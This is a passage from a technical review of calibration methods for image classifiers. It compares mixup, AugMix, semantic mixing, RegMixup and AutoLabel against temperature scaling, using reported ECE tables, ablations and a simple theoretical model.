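The main calibration comparison also omits temperature scaling. Thulasidasan and colleagues say that this method generally gives well-calibrated scores, but that it is applied after training, and they wanted to study the effect of labels during training. They include it only in later tests on noisy and unfamiliar images. This is reasonable for finding out what causes overconfidence, but it doesn't tell an engineer choosing a method whether mixup beats standard training followed by a fitted temperature.

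### Separating the labels from the images

Mixup changes both the images and the labels, and either change might improve calibration. More varied images are harder to memorise, which alone could hold confidence down. To separate the two effects, Thulasidasan and colleagues blended images as usual but gave each blend only the label of the image with the larger weight. A blend of 70% cat and 30% dog was labelled "cat". The calibration benefit disappeared, which fits the argument that mixing the labels improves calibration.

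The experiment doesn't quite isolate the effect of soft labels. A blend of 51% cat and 49% dog is labelled "cat", and a blend of 49% cat and 51% dog is labelled "dog", so the network learns to switch abruptly from one certain answer to the other, which could itself encourage overconfidence. Label smoothing is a useful comparison because it softens labels without blending images. Mixup generally did better than label smoothing on the smaller datasets, so matching the label to the blend probably adds something, but the ResNet-50 result shows that this extra benefit is not universal.

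Results from longer training also support the argument. Thulasidasan and colleagues trained most of their small networks for 200 epochs (passes through the training data). When they extended this to 1,000, the training loss approached zero for the standard networks but stayed well above zero for the mixup networks, whose calibration error showed no upward trend. Manifold mixup, which also blends signals inside the network, was less dependable. With the 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, its ECE was 22% after 200 epochs, against less than 5% for ordinary mixup, and fell to 6% only after 2,000 epochs.

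Another experiment tested VGG-16 on STL-10 images with increasing amounts of random noise. Accuracy fell more slowly with mixup. At one high noise level, the mixup network still classified about 25% of the images correctly, while the standard network was no better than chance, at 10%. The mixup network's confidence declined gradually, much as its accuracy did. The standard network's confidence first dropped, then rose again as the images became less like the training data. This is direct evidence that mixup can help with both accuracy and confidence on degraded images, but it comes from one network, one dataset and one kind of noise.

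### AugMix on corrupted images

The evidence on AugMix is broader. Hendrycks and colleagues tested it on ImageNet with ResNet-50 and on the CIFAR datasets with four network designs, whose results the table averages:

| Measure | Standard training | AugMix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, error on clean images | 23.9% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet-C, mean corruption error | 80.6% | 68.4% |
| CIFAR-10-C, error | 29.0% | 12.5% |
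| CIFAR-100-C, error | 55.6% | 38.3% |
| CIFAR-10, calibration error on clean images | 5.7% | 3.6% |
| CIFAR-10-C, calibration error | 23.0% | 8.5% |

The calibration figures are root-mean-square errors, so they are not comparable with the ECE values for mixup above. AugMix improved every measure in the table, and its gains on corrupted images did not make results on clean images worse. In the same experiments, mixup also reduced the average error on CIFAR-10-C, to 23.5%, and improved calibration there, but worsened it on clean images.

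The size of the ImageNet-C gain depends partly on the baseline. Hendrycks and Dietterich had reported a mean corruption error of 76.7% for ResNet-50, which would make the improvement 8.3 points rather than 12.2. Among the other methods in the comparison, AutoAugment without the operations that overlap with the benchmark reached 72.7%. Training on images redrawn in the style of paintings reached 73.3%, but it raised the error on clean images to 27.2%.

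AugMix reduced the error on all 15 corruptions, including noise and blur, which are not among its training operations. The largest drop was on contrast, from 79% to 58% of AlexNet's errors, even though Hendrycks and colleagues had excluded the contrast operation from training. However, AutoAugment made fewer errors than AugMix on fog, brightness and pixelation.

AugMix also made predictions more stable. In one test, the network classifies consecutive frames of short videos in which, for example, an image slowly gets brighter. On the CIFAR-10 version, the predicted class changed between neighbouring frames 4.3% of the time with standard training and 1.6% of the time with AugMix. The consistency loss directly rewards this kind of stability.

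These results complicate the explanation that one-class labels cause overconfidence, because AugMix keeps those labels and still improved calibration on both clean and corrupted images. Soft labels therefore can't be the only way to reduce overconfidence during training. Part of the improvement on corrupted images may come from higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between accuracy and a confidence that was too high.

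The ablation, which adds AugMix's components step by step, shows where the lower error comes from. It uses a 40-layer wide residual network:

| Training | CIFAR-10-C error | CIFAR-100-C error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 26.9% | 53.3% |
| One random chain of distortions per image | 17.0% | 43.6% |
| One random chain, with the consistency loss | 14.7% | 40.8% |
| Several chains blended with the original | 13.1% | 39.8% |
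| Full AugMix (blending and consistency loss) | 11.2% | 35.9% |

AugMix reduces CIFAR-10-C error by 15.7 points. The variety of the random augmentation chains accounts for 9.9 of those points, blending several chains with the original image for 3.9, and the consistency loss for 1.9. On CIFAR-100-C, the consistency loss and the blending contribute about equally, at 3.9 and 3.8 points.

Mixing itself therefore accounts for only about a quarter of AugMix's improvement on CIFAR-10-C. More mixing isn't always better either, since AugMix combined with mixup has an error of 13.3%. The ablation includes only classification errors, so we can't tell from it which component improves calibration.

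The claim of almost no extra computation fits mixup better than AugMix, whose consistency loss makes the network process three images where standard training processes one. Hendrycks and colleagues also trained the ImageNet networks with AugMix and AutoAugment for 180 epochs, twice the 90 they used when varying AugMix's settings.

### A theorem on when mixup helps

Experiments alone don't explain why mixup improves calibration on some networks and not on others. *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2022) analyzes the question in a model simple enough to solve exactly. The model has two equally common classes, labeled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. Each input $x$ consists of $p$ numbers, which equal the class mean $y\theta$ plus independent Gaussian noise. The noise has the same known variance for every coordinate and both classes, set to 1 here for simplicity.

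From $n$ training examples, the classifier estimates $\theta$ by the average

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i y_i$$

The classifier gives a new input $x$ the score $v = \hat{\theta}^\top x$, predicts the class by the sign of $v$, and assigns class 1 the probability $1/(1 + e^{-2v})$. This probability would be exact if $\hat{\theta}$ equaled $\theta$.

With limited data, the estimate also contains noise. Each of its $p$ coordinates has an error with variance $1/n$, so the squared length of the whole error is about $p/n$. Bayes' rule then gives the actual probability of class 1 among inputs with score $v$:

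$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-2\rho v}}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\hat{\theta}^\top \theta}{\|\hat{\theta}\|^2} \approx \frac{\|\theta\|^2}{\|\theta\|^2 + p/n}$$

Since $\rho$ is below 1, the classifier is overconfident. The noise lengthens the estimated vector, which makes the scores more extreme without adding information about the class. As the number of dimensions per training example increases, $\rho$ gets smaller and the classifier becomes more overconfident.

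Mixup replaces each example and label by a blend. Averaged over all pairs and mixing weights, the new estimate is

$$\hat{\theta}^{\text{mix}} = (1-t)\,\hat{\theta} + t\,\bar{x}\bar{y}, \qquad t = 2\,\mathbb{E}[\lambda(1-\lambda)]$$

where $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the average input and label. The classes are balanced, so $\bar{y}$ is close to zero and the second term nearly vanishes. What remains is the original estimate multiplied by $1-t$. For $\lambda$ drawn from Beta$(\alpha, \alpha)$, $t$ equals $\alpha/(2\alpha+1)$, and with $\alpha = 1$ mixup therefore shrinks every score by a third.

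Take an input that scores 1 without mixup, and let $\theta$ have length 1. The probabilities for class 1 are then:

| Dimensions per example, p/n | Actual probability | Standard training | Mixup, α = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 87.9% | 88.1% | 79.1% |
| 0.25 | 83.2% | 88.1% | 79.1% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 88.1% | 79.1% |

With 100 examples per dimension, standard training is almost perfectly calibrated, and mixup makes the classifier underconfident by nearly 9 points. With four examples per dimension, the two methods have calibration errors of similar size in opposite directions. With one example per dimension, mixup reduces the calibration error from 15 points to 6.

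Zhang, Deng and colleagues prove this pattern in general form. If $p/n$ lies within a certain range above zero and the length of $\theta$ is bounded, then for large $n$ and $p$, mixup lowers the ECE with high probability for some parameters of the Beta distribution. If $p/n is close enough to zero, any fixed amount of mixup raises the ECE. A third theorem shows that when the classes are far enough apart, going from no mixup to a small amount reduces the ECE more when $p/n$ is larger.

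They also considered test data whose class mean has moved from $\theta$ to $\theta'$. Mixup with suitable parameters still helps if $(\theta' - \theta)^\top \theta \le p/(2n)$. This condition restricts only shifts that push the two classes further apart along their original direction, although they read it as a limit on how large the shift may be. If the classes move closer together, as one might expect when noise or blur hides the features that distinguish them, the inequality always holds. The classifier then becomes more overconfident, so lowering its scores helps.

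To check the pattern on real images, they trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with $\alpha = 1$, varying the width from 10 to 3,000 units per layer and the depth from 1 to 24 hidden layers. Mixup reduced the ECE of the larger networks and sometimes increased that of the small ones, as the theory predicts. Mixup also helped with pseudo-labelling, in which a classifier labels extra images and then trains on those labels. Pseudo-labelling alone sometimes worsened the calibration of residual networks, and adding mixup at the last stage improved it.

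The analysis leaves out much of the difficulty of real classification by assuming two equally common classes whose noise has the same simple shape. With unequal classes, $\bar{y}$ is no longer near zero and the second term in the mixup estimate doesn't vanish. The classifier is also a simple average, whereas a deep network learns by reducing a loss step by step. One extension allows inputs produced by a nonlinear transformation of Gaussian data, but it assumes that the classifier can approximately undo the transformation. The main theorem guarantees only that a suitable amount of mixing exists, so the user still has to find it.

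Within this model, mixup has the same effect as temperature scaling, because multiplying every score by $1-t$ is the same as dividing it by a temperature of $1/(1-t)$. For $\alpha = 1$, the temperature is 1.5. It can't go above 2, because $\lambda(1-\lambda)$ never exceeds a quarter, but a fitted temperature has no such limit. The theorem therefore explains how mixing can correct overconfidence, but gives no reason to prefer it to recalibration when labelled images are available to fit a temperature. Zhang, Deng and colleagues suggest that mixup may be most useful when data is scarce and recalibration is less common.

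### Semantic mixing

Semantic mixing, a newer method, keeps soft labels but replaces pixel blending. Blending photos of a cat and a dog produces a double exposure that doesn't look like a cat, a dog or an animal with features of both. Luo, Tao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond One-Hot Labels* that confidence learned on such pictures carries over poorly to real photographs. They instead use a diffusion model, which generates an image by gradually removing noise under the guidance of a requested class. They generate several images from the same noise, shifting the request step by step from one class to another. The resulting pictures share a layout, while the object in them changes from, say, a cat into a dog.

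The requested proportions make poor labels because the object may change abruptly, so that a request for 60% cat produces an ordinary cat. Luo and colleagues therefore relabel each picture with CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. They compute CLIP's average features for each of the two classes and find the picture's position $\lambda_E$ on the line between the averages, with 0 at one class and 1 at the other. The label for the second class is then

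$$\lambda = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s(\lambda_E - 1/2)}}$$

The number $s$ sets how sharp the labels are. An image exactly at the second class's average gets a label of 88% with $s = 4$ and 76% with $s = 2.3$, the values used for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

The network trains on ordinary photographs, which keep their one-class labels and the usual loss, and on generated pictures, whose loss is the squared difference between prediction and label. The choice of loss matters when the network can only partly tell apart two similar pictures, one labelled 90/10 and the other 60/40. Luo and colleagues prove that cross-entropy then fits the sharper 90/10 label more closely, which raises confidence, while squared error misses both labels by the same amount.

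They report the ECE before and after temperature scaling. For ResNet-50 the results were:

| Training | CIFAR-10, before | CIFAR-10, after | CIFAR-100, before | CIFAR-100, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 3.75% | 0.97% | 13.59% | 2.93% |
| Mixup | 2.86% | 1.37% | 8.68% | 2.14% |
| AugMix | 3.29% | 0.63% | 10.93% | 2.49% |
| Semantic mixing | 0.54% | 0.54% | 1.29% | 1.29% |

Semantic mixing without any correction was better calibrated than the standard network after temperature scaling, a comparison the original mixup study did not make. It was also more accurate than standard training on both datasets. On ImageNet, its ECE before temperature scaling was 1.32%, compared with 9.10% for standard training and 7.07% for mixup. AugMix's weak result may be partly because Luo and colleagues lowered the weight of its consistency loss from the original 12 to 1, which they did because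 it improved accuracy.

Their ablation on CIFAR-100 supports the earlier finding that blending images without blending their labels doesn't improve calibration, this time with images that look far more natural. Adding generated images with one-class labels gave an ECE of 10.84%, compared with 1.29% for soft labels. The accuracy of the soft labels also mattered, since using the requested proportions without relabelling gave an ECE of 5.20%.

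The same ablation weakens the claim that realistic images are the decisive improvement. Keeping ordinary mixup images and replacing only cross-entropy with squared error reduced the ECE from 8.68% to 2.49%. This closed most of the gap between mixup and semantic mixing without any generated images, although realistic images still gave the best result.

Semantic mixing is also less simple than mixup. Generating the images took less than four hours on one GPU for either CIFAR dataset, but this excludes training the diffusion model and CLIP. CLIP also adds information from a huge collection of captioned images that the standard network was not trained on. The method still needs held-out data, because Luo and colleagues chose $s$ on validation images. Changing $s$ made the network more or less confident and could raise the ECE considerably, but after temperature scaling the ECE was low at every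 setting they tried.

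## The case that mixing mainly lowers confidence, and the test of temperature scaling

Mixup may reduce calibration error by lowering confidence on nearly every image, whether or not the network was too confident about it. This is a simpler explanation than the one mixup's supporters give, which is that the network has learned when to be unsure. Lowering confidence this way would reduce calibration error in an overconfident network, but would make a network underconfident if its confidence was already about right. If this explanation is correct, mixup does during training roughly what a temperature above 1 does afterwards, and its advantage should disappear when the networks trained with and without it are each given a fitted temperature.

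### Worse on clean images, better on corrupted ones

In the AugMix experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues, mixup raised the root-mean-square calibration error on clean CIFAR-10 from 5.7% to 13.9% and lowered it on CIFAR-10-C from 23.0% to 11.4%. Hu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, found the same pattern with an 18-layer residual network, $\alpha = 1$ and the ordinary ECE:

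| Test images | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, mixup | ECE, standard | ECE, mixup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.74% | 95.60% | 3.34% | 14.03% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 75.45% | 79.25% | 17.56% | 12.44% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 49.40% | 53.29% | 27.01% | 11.64% |

The ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but the accuracy in the first row limits how much of the error can be overconfidence. A network that is right on 95.6% of images can't be overconfident by more than 4.4 points on average, even if it is certain every time. At least 9.6 of the 14.03 points must therefore come from underconfidence.

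The same drop in confidence can worsen calibration on clean images and improve it on corrupted ones. Suppose mixup lowers confidence by 15 points everywhere. A network that was 3 points overconfident on clean images becomes 12 points underconfident, but on corrupted images its overconfidence falls from 18 points to 3. The actual calibration error on CIFAR-10-C is larger than 3%, probably because the corruptions differ so much in severity. Under light noise the network is almost as accurate as on clean images, so it is likely to be underconfident, while under heavy blur it may still be overconfident.

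If this explanation is right, mixing should also harm calibration on corrupted images once a network classifies most of them correctly. NoisyMix combines AugMix with a noisy form of mixup. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, it classified about 91.5% of CIFAR-10-C images correctly, but its ECE on that dataset was 20.76%, worse than with standard training. By the same arithmetic, at least 12 points of that error must be underconfidence.

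The size of the drop depends on $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.2$, mixup improved the 18-layer network's calibration on both CIFAR-10, where the ECE was 2.52% compared with 3.34% for standard training, and CIFAR-10-C, where it was 10.14%. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the clean ECE rose to 11.38%, whereas Thulasidasan and colleagues measured 1.9% with the same $\alpha$ and dataset, also using an 18-layer residual network. Hu and colleagues trained each network with only one random seed, so their individual values may be off. Still, the gap is so large that a value of $\alpha$ that worked in one set-up can't be trusted in another without a check.

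### Networks that were already well calibrated

A method that simply lowers confidence should do most harm where there is little overconfidence to remove. Maroñas, Ramos and Paredes (2020), in *On Calibration of Mixup Training for Deep Neural Networks*, trained a range of residual and densely connected networks on five datasets. Besides CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, these were SVHN (photographs of house numbers), Caltech Birds (200 species) and Stanford Cars (196 models). For birds and cars they started from networks already trained on ImageNet. The table gives averages over all networks:

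| Dataset | ECE, standard | ECE, mixup | ECE, mixup with corrective loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 | 11.57% | 3.71% | 2.42% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.41% | 4.35% | 1.62% |
| Birds | 2.39% | 14.22% | 4.95% |
| Cars | 2.06% | 18.13% | 2.84% |
| SVHN | 1.90% | 5.00% | 2.17% |

Mixup helped only on CIFAR-100, the one dataset where the standard networks were badly calibrated. On cars it raised the ECE almost ninefold and left accuracy practically unchanged, at 86.7%.

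Maroñas and colleagues explain the results differently. Mixup trains a network to move its prediction in a straight line from one class to another, regardless of how many real examples of each class lie in between. They argue that this gives calibrated probabilities only if the classes are related in that linear way, and suggest that the classes of CIFAR-100 are. They may be right, but they did not test this, and each network's starting error explains the same pattern without any assumption about the geometry of the classes.

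Their corrective loss also fits the simpler account. It adds a term to the usual loss that compares average confidence with accuracy in each batch of training images:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{CE} + \beta \cdot \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\bigl(\text{conf}(B_i) - \text{acc}(B_i)\bigr)^2$$

CE is the cross-entropy, $\beta$ sets the weight of the new term, and the bins $B_i$ group predictions by confidence. A single bin for the whole batch usually worked well. The new term can use either the blended images or the two originals. A large network is right nearly 100% of the time on original training images, so the term pushes its confidence toward that level and restores some of the confidence that mixup removed. Without mixup, the term hardly changed the ECE. Maroñas and colleagues explain that when training accuracy is close to 100%, the term pushes predictions toward the same certainty as the cross-entropy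 does.

Wang and colleagues report that Wen and colleagues, and separately Rahaman and Thiery, found worse calibration when they combined mixup with an ensemble than when they used either one alone. An ensemble averages its members' probabilities, so its confidence cannot exceed their average confidence. Suppose each network is right 85% of the time with 85% confidence, and the ensemble is right 88% of the time. The ensemble's confidence is then at most 85%, so it is underconfident even though each member is calibrated. After standard training, members are usually overconfident, and averaging helps correct this. Mixup already removes that overconfidence, so averaging its networks can make the ensemble underconfident.

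### Mixup after temperature scaling

None of these comparisons fits a separate temperature to each network before testing mixup against standard training. Any benefit of mixup beyond a general change in confidence should show in the error that remains after this scaling.

Wang and colleagues ran this test on SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes). They trained residual networks with 18, 50, 110 and 152 layers, both with standard training and with mixup at $\alpha$ values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1. This gives 48 comparisons, each based on averages of three runs. Mixup had the lower ECE in 29 of them before temperature scaling. After scaling, it had the lower ECE in 7, the same in 2 and the higher in 39. When these results are pooled with those at the best possible temperature, fitted on the test images, mixup had the higher error in about 82% of comparisons.

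Averaging their results over the four networks shows how large the differences are:

| Dataset | Before scaling: standard | Mixup, α = 0.1 | Mixup, α = 1 | After scaling: standard | Mixup, α = 0.1 | Mixup, α = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN | 2.5% | 2.4% | 13.8% | 0.76% | 1.04% | 1.12% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.6% | 2.5% | 11.3% | 0.73% | 1.08% | 0.86% |
| CIFAR-100 | 11.8% | 5.2% | 8.9% | 2.51% | 1.67% | 2.61% |
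| Tiny-ImageNet | 21.5% | 9.1% | 6.3% | 1.31% | 1.56% | 1.85% |

On Tiny-ImageNet, mixup with $\alpha = 1$ lowered the ECE from 21.5% to 6.3%. Temperature scaling, which fits a single number and needs no retraining, lowered it from 21.5% to 1.3%. Temperature scaling can therefore provide most of mixup's calibration benefit on clean images with less computation.

Most of mixup's 39 losses were below half a point, though, and the largest was 1.10 points. Three of its seven wins were larger than that. Six of the wins came on CIFAR-100, where mixup with $\alpha = 0.1$ beat standard training with all four networks, by 0.54 to 1.27 points. Luo and colleagues' results for ResNet-50 show the same split, with mixup ahead on CIFAR-100 and behind on CIFAR-10 after scaling.

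Five of the seven wins came from the two smaller networks. Zhang, Deng and colleagues had found that, before temperature scaling, mixup helped large networks most. The two findings are compatible because a large network has more excess confidence for mixup to remove, but temperature scaling also removes it.

A gain in accuracy can also matter more than such small differences in calibration. On CIFAR-100, mixup with $\alpha = 1$ raised average accuracy by 3.55 points and the ECE after temperature scaling by only 0.10, which most users would accept. On Tiny-ImageNet, the deeper networks had no such gain, and the 110-layer network's accuracy fell from 48.5% to 42.6%.

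### Why soft labels can make recalibration harder

If mixup only multiplied every score by the same number, a fitted temperature would cancel the change and the two networks would have the same ECE. The small differences that remain mean that mixup also changes confidence on some images relative to others.

Wang and colleagues suspected the softened labels, which earlier analysis had identified as one component of mixup. They trained four variants that each keep only part of the method. The table gives the average change in ECE after temperature scaling, relative to standard training:

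| Training image | Label | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blend of two (mixup, α = 1) | Blend of two | +0.36 | +0.13 | +0.10 | +0.51 |
| Original, shrunk towards the mean | Smoothed | +0.55 | +0.91 | +2.24 | +1.26 |
| Original | Blend of two | +0.55 | +0.78 | +1.56 | +1.14 |
| Blend of two from one class | That class | −0.21 | −0.11 | −0.69 | +0.13 |
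| Blend of any two | Class of one of them | −0.16 | −0.21 | −0.53 | +0.27 |

The Tiny-ImageNet averages include two more networks that started from earlier training. On the other three datasets, after temperature scaling, both variants with one-class labels were better calibrated than standard training, and both variants with soft labels were worse. Thulasidasan and colleagues found that mixup loses its calibration benefit without soft labels, but they measured the ECE before scaling. Soft labels can lower the error before scaling and raise the error that remains afterwards.

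The variants also provide some evidence in mixup's favour, because soft labels harmed calibration much more when the image contained no trace of the second class. On CIFAR-100, blending only the labels raised the ECE by 1.56 points, while blending the images as well reduced the increase to 0.10. In full mixup the image contains evidence of both classes in the label, and this seems to prevent most of the harm.

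A small constructed example shows how softer labels can defeat a single temperature. Take a two-class problem with easy images, which both networks classify correctly 99% of the time, and hard ones, which they get right 70% of the time:

| Images | Accuracy | Overconfident network | After T = 2 | Smoothed network | Temperature it needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 99% | 99.99% | 99% | 95% | 0.64 |
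| Hard | 70% | 84.5% | 70% | 75% | 1.30 |

The overconfident network's scores are twice as large as they should be on both groups, so a temperature of 2 corrects them fully. If the two groups are equally large, the smoothed network starts with a smaller average error (4.5 points compared with 7.7), but it is underconfident on the easy images and overconfident on the hard ones. A temperature of 0.64 would correct its confidence on the easy images but raise its confidence on the hard ones to 85%. The smoothed network has lost part of the distinction between easy and hard images that recalibration depends on.

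Mixup is less accurate when it blends the images but keeps one-class labels. The variant that does this with any two images was 3.04 points less accurate than standard training on Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-100 it was only 0.18 points more accurate than standard training, while full mixup gained 3.55 points.

### Blended images with one-class targets

Wang and colleagues looked for a way to keep mixup's accuracy without its soft labels. Their method blends the same two images, $a$ and $b$, twice, with different weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. If the network's scores change linearly with the blend, as mixup intends, its outputs are

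$$f_1 = \lambda_1 z_a + (1-\lambda_1) z_b, \qquad f_2 = \lambda_2 z_a + (1-\lambda_2) z_b$$

where $z_a$ and $z_b$ are the scores the network would give to the separate images. These are two equations with two unknowns, so the training program can solve for both. For the first image,

$$z_a = \frac{(1-\lambda_2) f_1 - (1-\lambda_1) f_2}{\lambda_1 - \lambda_2}$$

The loss then compares each recovered set of scores with that image's own one-class label. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, for example, $z_a$ is $1.125 f_1 - 0.125 f_2$. With weights of 0.6 and 0.5, it is $5 f_1 - 4 f_2$, which magnifies any error in the outputs. Wang and colleagues therefore tested a version that keeps the two weights more than 0.5 apart. That version also separates and remixes the signals inside the network.

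After temperature scaling, this version had a lower average ECE than standard training on all four datasets, by 0.04 to 0.53 points. It was also more accurate, by 0.41 points on SVHN, 1.41 on CIFAR-10, 3.38 on CIFAR-100 and 1.83 on Tiny-ImageNet. These accuracy gains nearly match those of mixup with $\alpha = 1$ on the two CIFAR datasets and exceed them on the other two. The calibration gains are small, but the accuracy results show that mixup's benefit for accuracy doesn't depend on soft targets.

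They also tried separating blends at test time, using a network already trained with ordinary mixup. They blended each test image with 15 random partners, recovered the image's own scores from each blend and averaged the predictions. For the 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, this lowered the ECE after scaling from 3.02% to 1.39%. But the method takes at least 15 passes through the network per image, and an ensemble of separately trained mixup networks was more accurate for the same number of passes.

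### When classes overlap

Temperature scaling also has limits. Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, asked whether it fails on some kinds of data where a change in training still works. They studied overlapping classes, where the same input can belong to either of two classes and even a perfect classifier could only assign each a probability of 50%.

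In their simplest case, each input is a single number and each class covers an interval, with the intervals overlapping in pairs. In each overlap, the training set contains examples of both classes close together. A network that fits every one of these examples with near certainty, and whose scores change little near each example, will also be nearly certain about new inputs in the overlap. It will often be wrong, because the class of the nearest training example is not a reliable guide to the class of a new input there.

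To see why a temperature can't repair this, suppose the network gives one of $k$ classes a high score and all the others a score of zero. In the overlap, the favoured class is right half the time and its partner the other half. After scaling, the favoured class has probability $p$, and the other $k-1$ classes share the rest equally. The average logarithmic loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log p - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{1-p}{k-1}$$

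The loss is lowest at $p = 1/2$, where it equals $\log 2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\log(k-1)$. A perfect classifier would reach $\log 2$, so the excess is 1.10 for 10 classes and 3.45 for 1,000. Temperature scaling can take probability away from the favoured class, but it cannot direct that probability to the partner class, because the partner's score is similar to those of the other classes.

Chidambaram and Ge prove a general version. For networks of this kind, the excess after scaling is at least of the order of $\log k$ times the amount of overlap, even with the best possible temperature for the true distribution. With many classes, that is no better in order of magnitude than giving every class the same probability. In the one-dimensional case, Mixup keeps the excess below a constant, however many classes there are, because blends of neighbouring examples from the two classes cover the overlap and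 train the network to predict intermediate probabilities.

Two restrictions keep the theorem from overturning Wang and colleagues' result. First, the theorem concerns all the predicted probabilities, whereas the ECE uses only the top one. In the example above, the scaled network has 50% confidence and 50% accuracy in the overlap, so its ECE there is zero. Second, the proof requires blending $d+1$ examples at a time for inputs with $d$ dimensions. A CIFAR image has 3,072 numbers, so this would mean blending 3,073 images. Chidambaram and Ge conjecture that blending two is enough for real neural networks, but they have not proved it.

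In one of their experiments, a network had to separate two classes of random points in 300 dimensions. When the classes were well apart, standard training plus temperature scaling had an ECE of 4.1%, and mixup without scaling had 11.6%. When the classes overlapped almost completely, the figures were 46.9% and 19.5%. They then created overlap in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN by pairing classes and switching some of the training labels within each pair. Mixup had the lower ECE at every noise level except on SVHN with unchanged labels.

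These experiments are weak evidence about temperature scaling, however, because the temperatures can't have been close to the best ones. On the random points with most overlap, the scaled network had a logarithmic loss of 4.30. A high enough temperature would have given each class a probability close to 50%, for a loss of about 0.69. On CIFAR-100 with clean labels, the scaled network's loss was 5.50, while equal probabilities for all 100 classes would have given 4.61. In all nine combinations of image dataset and noise level, scaling lowered the loss by 8 to 10%, as if the temperature had stopped a little above 1 each time. Chidambaram and Ge explain the small effect by saying that a much larger temperature would not minimise the logarithmic loss, but these numbers contradict that. Their scaled standard network had an ECE of 22.6% on clean CIFAR-10, whereas Wang and colleagues got below 1%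 with all four of their networks.

The proof still shows that temperature scaling has a weakness on data whose classes overlap. Ordinary mixup has yet to be tested against a properly fitted temperature on such data, so it is unclear whether it corrects that weakness.

### Corrupted images after scaling

Wang and colleagues tested only on clean images. A temperature fitted on clean images helps less on corrupted ones, so mixup could be more useful there. The experiments for RegMixup, a variant of mixup, include a comparison on corrupted images.

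RegMixup keeps the original images in training and adds the blended ones as a second term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{CE}(\text{original batch}) + \eta \, \text{CE}(\text{blended batch})$$

With $\eta = 1$, both terms count equally. The first still rewards certainty on unmixed photographs, so the second can use much stronger mixing. The best values of $\alpha$ were 10 and 20, which make most blends close to half and half, while ordinary mixup did best at 0.3 on the CIFAR datasets. The researchers chose all these values to maximize accuracy.

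The next table gives calibration errors for a 28-layer wide residual network after temperature scaling, using bins with equal numbers of predictions:

| Test images | Standard | Mixup | RegMixup | AugMix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.34% | 1.16% | 0.50% | 1.67% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 12.62% | 7.93% | 9.08% | 4.56% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.84% | 1.98% | 1.76% | 5.54% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 9.94% | 10.45% | 7.93% | 12.15% |

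Mixup remained clearly better than standard training on CIFAR-10-C but was slightly worse on CIFAR-100-C. With ResNet-50 it was better on both, by 1.5 and 7.1 points. The wide network was also better calibrated with mixup on clean images, so mixup doesn't always give worse calibration than standard training after temperature scaling, at least with $\alpha$ as low as 0.3.

The published calibration error of mixup on CIFAR-10-C is 7.93% both before and after scaling. The fitted temperature of 0.73 should have changed it, so one of the two values may be a copying error. The ordinary ECE after scaling, 7.54% for mixup and 12.64% for standard training, supports the same conclusion as the earlier figures.

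The fitted temperatures are good evidence that mixup lowers confidence. With standard training they were 1.32 on CIFAR-10 and 1.33 on CIFAR-100, so both networks were overconfident. With mixup they fell to 0.73 and 1.09, so the same $\alpha$ made the network underconfident on CIFAR-10 but left it slightly overconfident on CIFAR-100.

Even after temperature scaling raised its confidence, the mixup network was better calibrated than the standard network on CIFAR-10-C, so lower confidence alone can't explain the difference. As with AugMix, higher accuracy on corrupted images is probably part of the explanation.

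AugMix's results vary just as much. It was by far the best on CIFAR-10-C and the worst of the four on the other three test sets. It didn't reach acceptable accuracy with the training recipe used for the other methods, so it was trained with a different one. The differences therefore don't all come from the augmentation.

On ImageNet, the methods differed less after temperature scaling. With ResNet-50, the calibration error on clean images was 1.81% for standard training and 1.29% for mixup. On ImageNet-R, which consists of paintings, cartoons and other renditions of the same kinds of object, the errors were 13.56% and 12.08%, respectively. On a set of sketches, mixup had the higher error, at 15.26% compared with 14.48% for standard training.

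### Setting the softness by measurement

Mixup softens a label according to the blending weight, regardless of how hard the blend is for the network to classify. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *What Are Effective Labels for Augmented Data?*, proposed AutoLabel, which sets the softness from the network's measured calibration. They developed it mainly for methods that keep one-class labels, such as AugMix. They were concerned that a heavily distorted picture may be hard even for people to recognise, so a label of 100% trains the network to assign full confidence to images it can't identify.

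AutoLabel sorts the distorted images by how far they are from the originals. For AugMix, this distance depends on the number of operations in the chain and on the share of the original image in the final blend. After each pass through the training data, the program applies the same distortions to held-out images and updates the target for the true class at each distance:

$$\tilde{y}_{\text{new}} = \tilde{y}_{\text{old}} - a \cdot \text{ECE} \cdot \text{sign}(\text{confidence} - \text{accuracy})$$

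The number $a$ is a step size. If the network has 90% confidence and 75% accuracy on held-out images with a certain distortion, its ECE is 0.15, and a step size of 0.1 lowers a target of 1 to 0.985. If the network were underconfident, the target would rise. The target always stays between the measured accuracy and 1, and the other classes share the remainder equally.

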